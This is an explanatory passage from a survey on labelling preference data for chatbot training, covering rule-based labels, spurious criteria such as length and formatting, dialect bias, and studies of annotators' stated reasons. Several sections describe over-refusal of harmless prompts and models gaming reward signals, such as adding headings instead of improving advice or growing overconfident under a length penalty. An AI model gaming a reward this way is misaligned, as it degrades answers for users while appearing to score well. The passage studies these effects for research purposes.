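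Llama-3.3-70B assigns ten attributes. Six concern the prompt: its topic, whether it has an educational, historical or fictional framing, and whether it asks for a specific method or for step-by-step instructions. The other four record whether the response refuses, gives useful information, adds caveats or points to sources of help. Eight hand-written rules turn the attributes into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst as helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict is labelled as preferred. If the verdicts are equal, or the rules don't cover one of the responses, the pair gets no label.

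The attributes allow only 5,120 combinations, so the researchers could check the rules exhaustively. They used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to confirm that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same response. They also found 476 combinations that no rule covers. A constitution in ordinary English cannot be checked this way, since "be concise" and "be thorough" conflict on some prompts and not on others.

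A label that anyone can recompute from the stored attributes can still be wrong if those attributes are wrong. Suppose a student asks, for a class, why mixing two cleaning products is dangerous. Llama should record a chemistry topic and an educational framing, with no request for a method or steps. The table shows what happens if it mistakenly records a request for steps.

| Llama's record | Verdict on an informative answer | Verdict on a refusal | Preferred response |
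|---|---|---|---|
| No request for steps | Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | The answer |
| Request for steps | Harmful compliance | Justified refusal | The refusal |

One wrong attribute reverses the label, and the rules will repeat the mistake every time. On 200 prompts that six people had annotated, Llama recorded a request for steps 43 times when the people's most common answer was that there was none, and it never made the opposite mistake. It identified fictional framing perfectly and historical framing 97% of the time, but matched people on the topic only 79% of the time. For eight of the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, it offered support or declined instead of listing attributes, so the method had no attributes for those prompts, where a mistake might matter most.

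The researchers also found that the attributes Llama assigned to a prompt depended on the response shown with it. In an earlier version, Llama assigned prompt and response attributes together, and in 291 of 481 pairs it gave the same prompt different attributes for the two responses. The researchers fixed this by having Llama assign attributes to each prompt once, on its own. The preferred response changed in 65 of the 465 pairs that still had a label.

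The researchers then trained Gemma-4-12B on those 465 pairs with DPO, in five runs. They measured how often the model refused 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and 655 toxic prompts.

| Training | Refusals of harmless prompts | Refusals of toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| After training, earlier labels | 43.81% | 84.74% |
| After training, corrected procedure | 40.82% | 84.98% |

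Training led to about 58 fewer refusals of harmless prompts, but also about seven fewer refusals of toxic ones. Most of the improvement came with the 65 changed labels, a large effect for so few pairs. In a separate comparison on 443 of the pairs, labels that Llama gave directly as a judge left refusals of harmless prompts at 45.6%, while the rules' labels reduced them to 40.5%. This comparison was uneven because the rule-based method had selected the pairs. The refusal counts are based on text patterns in the first 400 characters, so they don't show whether answers not counted as refusals were safe or useful.

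The researchers distinguish between a reproducible label and a correct attribute, a distinction that applies to language-model judges more widely. They cite Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), who found that two judges gave highly consistent verdicts but were strongly biased by the order of the responses. Stored attributes at least let a reviewer find the doubtful step and try another model there. When the researchers took the prompt attributes from GLM-4.5-Air instead of Llama, 46 of the 465 labels reversed and 10 disappeared. With Mistral Large, 40 reversed and 29 disappeared.

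## Audits of data and rules: spurious and biased criteria

A second model can expose a wrong attribute, but a rule can work as its author intended and still reward the wrong thing. To find such rules, researchers look for features that correlate with preferred responses and for the kinds of pairs on which a rule fails.

### Finding the criteria in a preference dataset

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that doesn't require guessing the criteria in advance. The audit converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active on a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of it, negative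 if the second does, and zero if the feature doesn't separate them. This value is much like a labelling function's vote, but the rule behind it is learned from the data instead of written by a person.

At this stage the features have no names. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes the difference in words. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed this test.

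The last step tests whether each feature predicts the annotators' choices:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted. Because length has its own term, $\beta$ measures how much the feature adds at a given length difference. The table gives some of the results, converted into changes in the win rate. In Community Alignment, people chose between answers that one model had written to reflect different values. In the Reddit data, comments are compared by upvotes.

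| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
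| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Because the responses were in random order, each change again equals $2p-1$, where $p$ is the accuracy of a rule that favours the feature. A change of 19 points therefore means that the response with more Markdown won about 59.5% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, a rule that voted against refusals would be right about 65% of the time, better than any rule that Hauptvogel and colleagues wrote for HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF, a rule that favoured going along with violent or illegal requests would be right only about 43% of the time. A team that applied a rule from one dataset to the other would be training a chatbot to do what the second group of annotators disliked.

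Less serious preferences also reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF, much as the harmful-word counts showed opposite patterns in Hauptvogel and colleagues' datasets.

The audit also suggests why rules did so badly on HH-RLHF. The features achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices on Chatbot Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Short descriptions of the responses capture little of what HH-RLHF's annotators were responding to. Part of what they miss may be factual accuracy, which embeddings are unlikely to represent. For that reason, Movva and colleagues left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

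### Do the features match people's reasons?

Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, and the audit had not used these explanations. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of them with the four most active features on the same pair. It found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of these features, compared with 33.3% for four random features that were inactive on the pair.

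The gap is good evidence that the features are related to what annotators notice. But the matching must have been fairly lenient, since a third of the explanations matched features that didn't distinguish the two responses. Two in five explanations matched none of the active features. In one failed match, the annotator praised a plot outline for being well structured, while the top feature concerned time management.

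Even a match would not prove that the feature caused the choice. Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with annotators' choices and may not affect them. In the sustainability result, annotators strongly disfavoured responses that gave environmental advice, but they were probably objecting to irrelevance. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that people had mostly asked about something else and the responses had brought up sustainability unprompted. Three-quarters of the annotators also placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so a general dislike of environmental advice would be surprising. A rule that marked down eco-friendly suggestions would match the annotators' choices on about two-thirds of its votes in this dataset, but it would be wrong for someone who wanted a low-carbon holiday.

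### How a spurious criterion gets into a rule

Spurious criteria can enter rules when the rule writer substitutes something easy to measure for the annotator's reason. For example, an annotator writes that a response is thorough, and the rule writer counts words because thoroughness is hard to program. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures biases in reward models by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type. Any of these counts would also make a valid labelling function, so the same code can be used to measure quality in one project and bias in another.

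Small samples can also make spurious rules look accurate. Suppose a team tests 50 rules that vote at random, each on 100 labelled pairs. Each rule has a 2.8% chance of being right on 60 or more pairs, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one rule does so is about 76%. The team would then have a rule with at least 60% measured accuracy and, quite possibly, a plausible explanation of why it works. Testing the rule on a fresh sample would usually show that it does no better than chance.

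A fresh sample won't expose a habit that the raters share, such as voting for neat formatting whether or not the content is better. The same can be true of prejudice. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes an experiment from *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The 2021 paper suggests that some annotators mistook markers of the dialect for obscenity.

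### Why more data does not cure a bad rule

A rule's mistakes are all biased in the same direction, unlike a careless rater's. On 10,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, the Markdown rule would vote on about 4,500 and get about 1,800 of those wrong, always in favour of the response with more formatting.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain why collecting more pairs does not solve this. They use a simplified model of DPO in which some features of a response determine its quality and others are spurious. Training can make the model rely on a spurious feature in two ways. The preferred responses may have more of it on average, as they have more Markdown on Chatbot Arena. Or the feature may correlate with a real difference in quality, for instance if responses with better advice also tend to contain more bold type. Both depend on where the pairs come from, so more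 pairs from the same source would have the same problem.

In the original data, headings may have accompanied good answers because careful writers use them. But once the language model starts producing its own responses during training, it can add headings to any answer, which is usually easier than improving the advice. The headings then no longer indicate quality, but they still raise the score.

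### Length bias in 2026

Length is the best-documented spurious criterion, and developers have spent years trying to remove it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would rank the two correct versions above the wrong answer equally often.

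None of the five did. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance on answers of normal length, but it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to stop them favouring length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Biases other than length remain. Fein and colleagues also found that all five models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length, verbosity, formatting, emojis, exclamation marks and hedging as features that can sway a reward model regardless of a response's quality.

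Correcting one of these biases can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained a small chatbot with reinforcement learning and penalized it for each word-piece it wrote. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 word-pieces to 170, as intended. But the chatbot's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same throughout.

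Lamparth and colleagues argue that the pressure to score well moved from length to confidence, because the easiest words to cut are often those that express doubt. The rise in confidence is small, and shorter answers may also have left the chatbot less room to work out the facts. A team that measured only length would have recorded a success and missed the rise in confidence.

They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that the correction had succeeded. Five showed real quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve others reported an improvement in the trained model but didn't check whether it had picked up a different bias, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on a trained model.

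### Word lists and dialect

A spurious criterion can also harm mainly one group of people. One natural way to program the reason "it was rude" is a list of offensive words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines such a list, which Google's researchers had used to clean C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. They removed any page containing a word on the list. The list was originally meant to keep certain words out of a search engine's suggestions.

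The study estimated the dialect of each page with a statistical model. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Most of the removed material was also not the kind the list was meant to remove. In a sample of removed pages, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and others dealt with medicine, science and law.

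Classifiers trained on human labels have a similar problem. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective, a public tool for detecting toxic language, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, at 95%. They also trained their own classifier on tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. It misclassified 46.3% of the harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the harmless White-aligned ones.

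Yet the classifier was more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. The crowdworkers had probably called most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that did the same was usually right by their standard. Breaking accuracy down by group would therefore have been misleading. The team would have had to look at which mistakes the classifier made and whether the labels were fair.

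In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues told some annotators which dialect each tweet was probably in. With this information, the average rating of how offensive the African American English tweets could be to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result suggests that including the likely dialect would be a simple way to improve annotators' instructions before anyone writes a rule.

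The evidence on preference data is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts with response pairs, both in the original and automatically translated into African American English. Accuracy was four percentage points lower on the translations on average, a statistically significant drop for 12 models. All 17 gave the translated responses lower scores. But the translations sounded only moderately natural. On pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models significantly favoured the mainstream version, while nine favoured the African American English one. Some models may therefore have been reacting to awkward writing in the automatic translations.

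### Rules that work for one group and not another

In weak supervision, the same problem can arise without any prejudice in the labels. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that uses a credit-score threshold to label loan applications. The rule may work well for long-term residents and badly for recent immigrants, who have had less time to build up a score. In a census dataset, one of the paper's rules was 90% to 100% accurate for one group and 60% to 70% for another.

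They model this by supposing that each rule has a centre, the kind of example it suits best, and that its strength declines with distance:

$$\theta(x) = \frac{\theta}{1 + d(x_{\text{centre}},\, x)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the rule's strength at the centre and $d$ is the distance from the centre. If one group's examples lie far enough away, the rule's accuracy for that group approaches 50%, even if the true labels treat both groups equally. An ordinary label model gives the rule the same weight everywhere, so it can't account for this drop in accuracy.

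The effect on a trained model can be large. Shin and colleagues compared how often a classifier flagged comments from two groups in CivilComments, a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The gap was 8.3 percentage points when the classifier was trained on human labels and 56 points when it was trained on weak labels, although accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 85.4%.

Overall accuracy hides such failures when one group is small. In the following invented example, a rule votes on 1,000 pairs in two dialects.

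| Dialect | Pairs | Right votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 585 | 65% |
| Second | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Both | 1,000 | 615 | 61.5% |

The rule's accuracy of 61.5% looks slightly better than that of the best of Hauptvogel and colleagues' rules for HH-RLHF. A label model would count each of the rule's votes as evidence for the response it picked, but in the second dialect a vote is evidence for the other response. If the rule abstained on that dialect, its coverage would fall to 90% and its accuracy would rise to 65%.

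Even with human labels, the team might not notice the rule's errors in the second dialect. A random sample of 100 pairs would contain about ten in that dialect, and the rule would be right on about three. Random guessing would get three or fewer right 17% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the rule does worse than chance. With 50 pairs in the second dialect, the rule would be right on about 15, and guessing would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time. The team therefore has to sample the smaller group deliberately, and it should do the same for rarer types of prompt.

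Shin and colleagues also propose a repair. They use Fu and colleagues' three-rule calculation to estimate each rule's accuracy separately for each group. Where a rule works much better for one group, they match every example in the other group to a similar one in the first and copy the rule's vote on that match. On CivilComments, this cut the gap from 56 points to between 3 and 5, but F1 fell from 22.3 to 7.0 or less, so the classifier became much worse at identifying toxic comments. On another set of hateful posts, the repair improved both fairness and F1. On the census data, one version nearly doubled the gap. A team would need human labels to know whether the repair had improved fairness and accuracy or made either worse.

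### Pairs that differ in one feature

The most direct test of a criterion is to change it and leave everything else alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives instructions for doing this with a language model. Under one instruction, the model rewrites a response so that it touches on many topics without detail. Under another, it writes a more specific version about as long as the vague one, so that length can't explain a preference between them.

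A team could test the figures rule by adding irrelevant numbers to one copy of a response. The rule will always vote for the padded copy, which shows that it doesn't measure usefulness. But the team has to suspect a feature before it can test for it this way. Rewriting can also change more than intended, as the dialect translations may have done.

Such pairs can also go into the training data. Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features, and mark each response as the winner half the time. A tie has no training effect if the model already scores the two responses equally, so they choose the ties whose responses the model scores most differently.

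They tested this on a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating largely determined the right choice. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlated with the right choice in training but with the wrong one in the test. With 500 ties chosen in this way, the model was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a similar test with emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers could build perfect ties for the hotels because they had generated the profiles. They leave open how to make reliable ties for ordinary chatbot responses.

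### Length controls

A simpler check needs only labelled pairs and word counts. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is right. A rule that always votes for the longer answer scores 100 percentage points, and a rule unaffected by length should score about zero.

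Suppose a rule is right on 80% of pairs where the longer response won and on 40% of the others. If longer responses won 70% of the time, the rule's overall accuracy would be 68%. On a set with equal numbers of each, it would be 60%, which is a better guide to what the rule adds beyond length. The same study found a larger fall for a related shortcut. Models that judged answers about images scored above 65% when the more informative answer was usually right, but only slightly better than chance after the researchers balanced the data.

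These controls test the rule on existing responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of pairs can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. They recommend training at least two different starting models with the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the new responses. Under this recommendation, a team that has deleted its length rule would check the chatbot as well as the labels.

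### Reviewing rules and changing labels

People can also read the rules and object to them. Movva and colleagues asked three machine-learning researchers to review 47 features that predicted preferences. By majority, they found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful for learning what people prefer. This is encouraging, but the study didn't test whether reviewers would spot a spurious feature.

Reading a rule may not be enough to audit it. The list that filtered C4 was public, but researchers found the difference between 42% and 6.2% only when they counted the pages it had removed. Reviewers should probably see a rule together with a sample of its votes, including those that go against the human label. Reading the actual pairs also explained the sustainability result.

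If the human labels are at fault, a team can change them. Movva and colleagues looked for pairs in Chatbot Arena where one response refused and the other provided unsafe content, and where people had mostly voted for the unsafe one. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of this feature and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points (the researchers call it 37%). Guessing would score 25%, so the original model strongly preferred unsafe answers, while the new one was right a little less than half the time. Scores on other abilities, such as mathematics, did not change significantly.

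This was an effective use of 1,000 labels, but it required knowing which ones to change. It also replaced the voters' preferences with the developer's. Few people would object to that when the request was dangerous, but a developer could use the same method to override users who rightly disliked a needless refusal.

Formatting is harder to settle because annotators disagree. In Community Alignment, most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs, so no single correction would suit both groups. The researchers got slightly better predictions by fitting this one preference separately for each person, without personalising preferences about politics or values.

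### Removing a bias once someone has found it

Human labels and reward models have biases too, and a defender of rules can argue that a written rule is at least easy to inspect and remove. If a word list penalises a dialect, the team can delete those words, rerun the remaining rules and see which labels change. A reward model's bias towards flattery can't be removed this way because it isn't written as a separate rule.

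Fein and colleagues tried something close to that. They compared a reward model's internal activity on long and short versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and subtracted it. This reduced the length bias without making the model noticeably less accurate. The method also worked for hedging and answer order, but it didn't work well for flattery or for a preference for particular language models' writing styles, which seem to be entangled with too many other things.

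The reply is strongest for simple rules, but a model already trained on the bad labels still needs retraining, and removing one rule may achieve little if near-duplicates of it remain. A prompt to a language model is as easy to delete as a simple rule but harder to correct, because a tendency to favour long answers would be in the model that applies the prompt.

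## Studies of annotators: whether stated reasons explain choices

People can remove a bad rule only if they recognise it as bad, and a rule that comes from an annotator's own words looks trustworthy. Trusting it assumes that annotators know why they preferred a response, and psychologists have questioned this kind of self-knowledge for about fifty years.

### Stockings, faces and made-up reasons

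*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Preference data may contain a similar effect, since Wang and colleagues' annotators chose the second response slightly more often than the first. An annotator swayed by position will presumably write down some other reason.

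In another of their experiments, which is closer to judging a chatbot's tone, people watched an interview with a teacher who came across as either warm or cold. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most viewers of the warm version found them attractive and most viewers of the cold one found them irritating. Viewers of the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them dislike the traits. Similarly, an annotator who dislikes a response because it is wrong might complain about its tone, and a rule writer might then penalise the tone.

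Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices using general ideas about what usually influences such choices. In several experiments, people who only read a description of the situation predicted much the same influences that participants reported. On this account, reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A glaring factual error would meet both conditions, but the order of two responses on a screen would not.

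Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings experiment rest on a mistaken view of what introspection should be able to reveal. A shopper could know that one pair seemed finer without knowing what made it seem so.

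Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even when the faces looked quite different and people had unlimited time, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

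People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen; one person praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people usually make up reasons even for their real choices, but true and false reasons can sound equally confident. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was cited constantly but that no experimental programme was continuing its work.

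### Swapping the response an annotator chose

*Aligning to Illusions* applies the same method to preference labelling. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For half of their choices, they then saw only the selected response on a new page and wrote a justification. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead.

Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and did not object to the other 91% (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 annotators objected to none of their four swaps. Nine of those 39 described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have had suspicions that they didn't mention at the time.

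The experiment tests whether the reason an annotator gives after choosing depends on the choice or on what the annotator sees next. Each annotator chose before the swap, and an ordinary platform would have recorded that choice correctly, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. Language models sorted the written reasons into four groups, and a manual check followed.

| Content of the reason | Number | Share | Example |
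|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Fits the swapped-in response | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one swap, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The annotator chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

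The reason about a list of steps would produce a rule that votes against the response the annotator had chosen, which had no list. BabbleLabble's filter, which tests each rule on the example it came from, would remove that rule. But in ordinary annotation, where nothing is swapped, an annotator who invents a reason will invent one that fits the chosen response, so the resulting rule will pass the filter.

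A more encouraging result is that, of the 111 reasons that were specific enough to trace and came from annotators who didn't report the swap, 69 (62%) fit the original response, which was no longer on the screen. The study treats this as a sign that people detected the swap without being aware of it. A simpler explanation is that many wrote from memory without rereading the page, which would also explain why they missed the swap.

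Either way, these reasons preserved information from the original comparison. But they don't prove that the remembered feature caused the choice, because people can remember what a response contained without knowing why they liked it. The comment about Columbus is better evidence than most, because "further details" implies a comparison with the other response.

The sample was small, and tracing a reason to a response is harder than spotting an objection. A second review moved 13 reasons out of the group that fit the swapped-in response. The page also hid the alternative, while many professional platforms keep both responses visible. Asking for the reason while both are on the screen should make it easier for annotators to write about the comparison they made. This would help less with the 71 vague reasons, which a rule writer could not use.

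### Annotators without a settled preference

A stated reason can't explain a preference the annotator doesn't have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some human feedback reflects no real preference. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call such a rating a non-attitude, an answer someone gives only because the task requires one.

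A constructed preference is one that people assemble on the spot from whatever stands out. One annotator twice rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, giving it 87 and later 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Both reasons could be sincere, but they would lead to opposing rules.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures don't show how common either type is.

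Their main result comes from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each person and theme, such as privacy, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the same person's ratings}}$$

A value near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts.

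For a rule that labels prompts as harmful, a change of this size could raise or lower measured accuracy by up to 18.6 percentage points without any change to the rule. Tuning the rule's threshold to all annotators' labels would also make it more permissive than tuning it to only the consistent annotators' labels.

It isn't clear that the filtered labels are better, though. The measure counts all variation within a theme as inconsistency, so an annotator who distinguishes minor privacy problems from serious ones gets a worse score. Majority labels on borderline prompts also change easily. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the majority label on 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half also changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

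A safer first step is to repeat some items. They recommend showing each annotator 5% to 8% of the items again, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A team could then measure a rule's accuracy on the pairs where people repeated their choice. If the rule is no more accurate on those pairs than on the others, unstable labels probably aren't limiting its accuracy.

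Unstable labels may harm a reward model most when the two responses have similar scores. *Aligning to Illusions* reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, and a reward model trained on the result disagreed with one trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps instead led to disagreement on 23%.

### How the question changes the reason

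Even a careful annotator may give different reasons when the question changes. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate each response in 500 pairs separately, from 1 to 7, and also choose between the two responses in each pair. The two methods gave different results for about 60% of pairs.

In most of those differences, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in about 14% of all pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

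For 50 instructions, the researchers also asked separate groups of annotators to explain their ratings or rankings. One instruction contained a passage about the video game series *Age of Empires* and a question about what the series is. One response summarised the passage and the other copied it almost word for word. All three people who compared the responses preferred the copy, praising its completeness or detail. The people who rated the responses separately gave the summary a slightly higher average score, and one complained that the copy "simply copies the input".

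The first group's reasons suggest a rule that favours detail, while the complaint suggests a rule against copying. These rules would vote for different responses on this pair. In the examples Bansal and colleagues discuss, annotators explaining rankings stressed differences between responses, while those explaining ratings discussed one response's merits or faults. But when one response named the wrong footballer as Manchester United's top scorer, both groups gave the same reason.

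A comparison can also hide faults that both responses share. Both answers about *Age of Empires* broke off mid-sentence. Four of the six raters mentioned this, but none of the three people comparing the answers did. Liu and Wang's objection to writing rubrics from comparisons therefore also applies to people. Rationales for comparisons are a poor source of rules about minimum requirements, so a team that wants such rules should also ask people to assess responses one at a time.

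How well a type of feedback appears to work also depends on the test. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 responses from a chatbot. When people compared the chosen responses with another model's, a reward model trained on rankings improved the win rate by 11.2 points and one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated the responses separately, the gains were 4.3 points with the rankings model and 5.0 with the ratings model. A rule drawn from comparisons could likewise look better if it is tested only on other comparisons.

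### Whose reason becomes the rule

Two annotators can both give accurate reasons for opposite choices. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. Leaving aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and identified ten causes, including the six below. A disagreement could have more than one.

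| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

These are the researchers' explanations, not the annotators', and the researchers agreed only moderately on them (kappa just under 0.6). Length is still strikingly prominent. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other 53. "It covers everything" would be a reasonable explanation for choosing the longer response, and "it gets to the point" for choosing the shorter one.

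If three of five annotators prefer the long answer, a rule based on the majority's reason will vote for long answers every time and lose the other two annotators' view. Standard reward models have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that these models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. A rule can at least abstain on the kinds of prompt that divide people, or a developer can let users choose which version of the rule applies.

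A majority vote is the wrong way to settle disagreements about errors. If two annotators miss a wrong date and a third spots it, the third annotator's reason should become the rule. The team therefore has to decide whether a disagreement is about taste or about something it can check.

Annotators may also mean different things by the same word. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeating items won't reveal the difference if each annotator applies their own meaning consistently, so the team would have to ask them what they mean.

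### The case for using stated reasons

People sometimes know quite well how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices.

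The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Excluding the many participants who relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants also described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of them, which suggests that participants weren't just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

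Annotators have a harder task, because they get no list of the ways in which two responses differ. The film result may be the better guide, since attributes such as plot and dialogue are closer to the qualities of a text. Annotators also write each rationale about one choice, while these participants summarised 100. Movva and colleagues found that 60.4% of explanations matched a feature separating the responses, which is consistent with annotators' reasons being informative but incomplete.

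A team could use Morris and colleagues' method. After annotators compared a batch of pairs, the team could show them the codes from its codebook, ask how much each one mattered, and compare their answers with weights fitted to their choices. This would work best if the coded features varied separately. If long responses were always the detailed ones, the team could not tell from the choices whether length or detail mattered.

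Another defence of stated reasons is that they can be good criteria even if they didn't cause the choice. A teacher might mark down an essay out of irritation and then write that its second claim lacks evidence. If the claim does lack evidence, the comment is useful whatever prompted it. An annotator swayed by the order of the responses might say they chose one because it gives figures. That could be a sensible criterion for questions about quantities if the annotator still endorses it on reflection.

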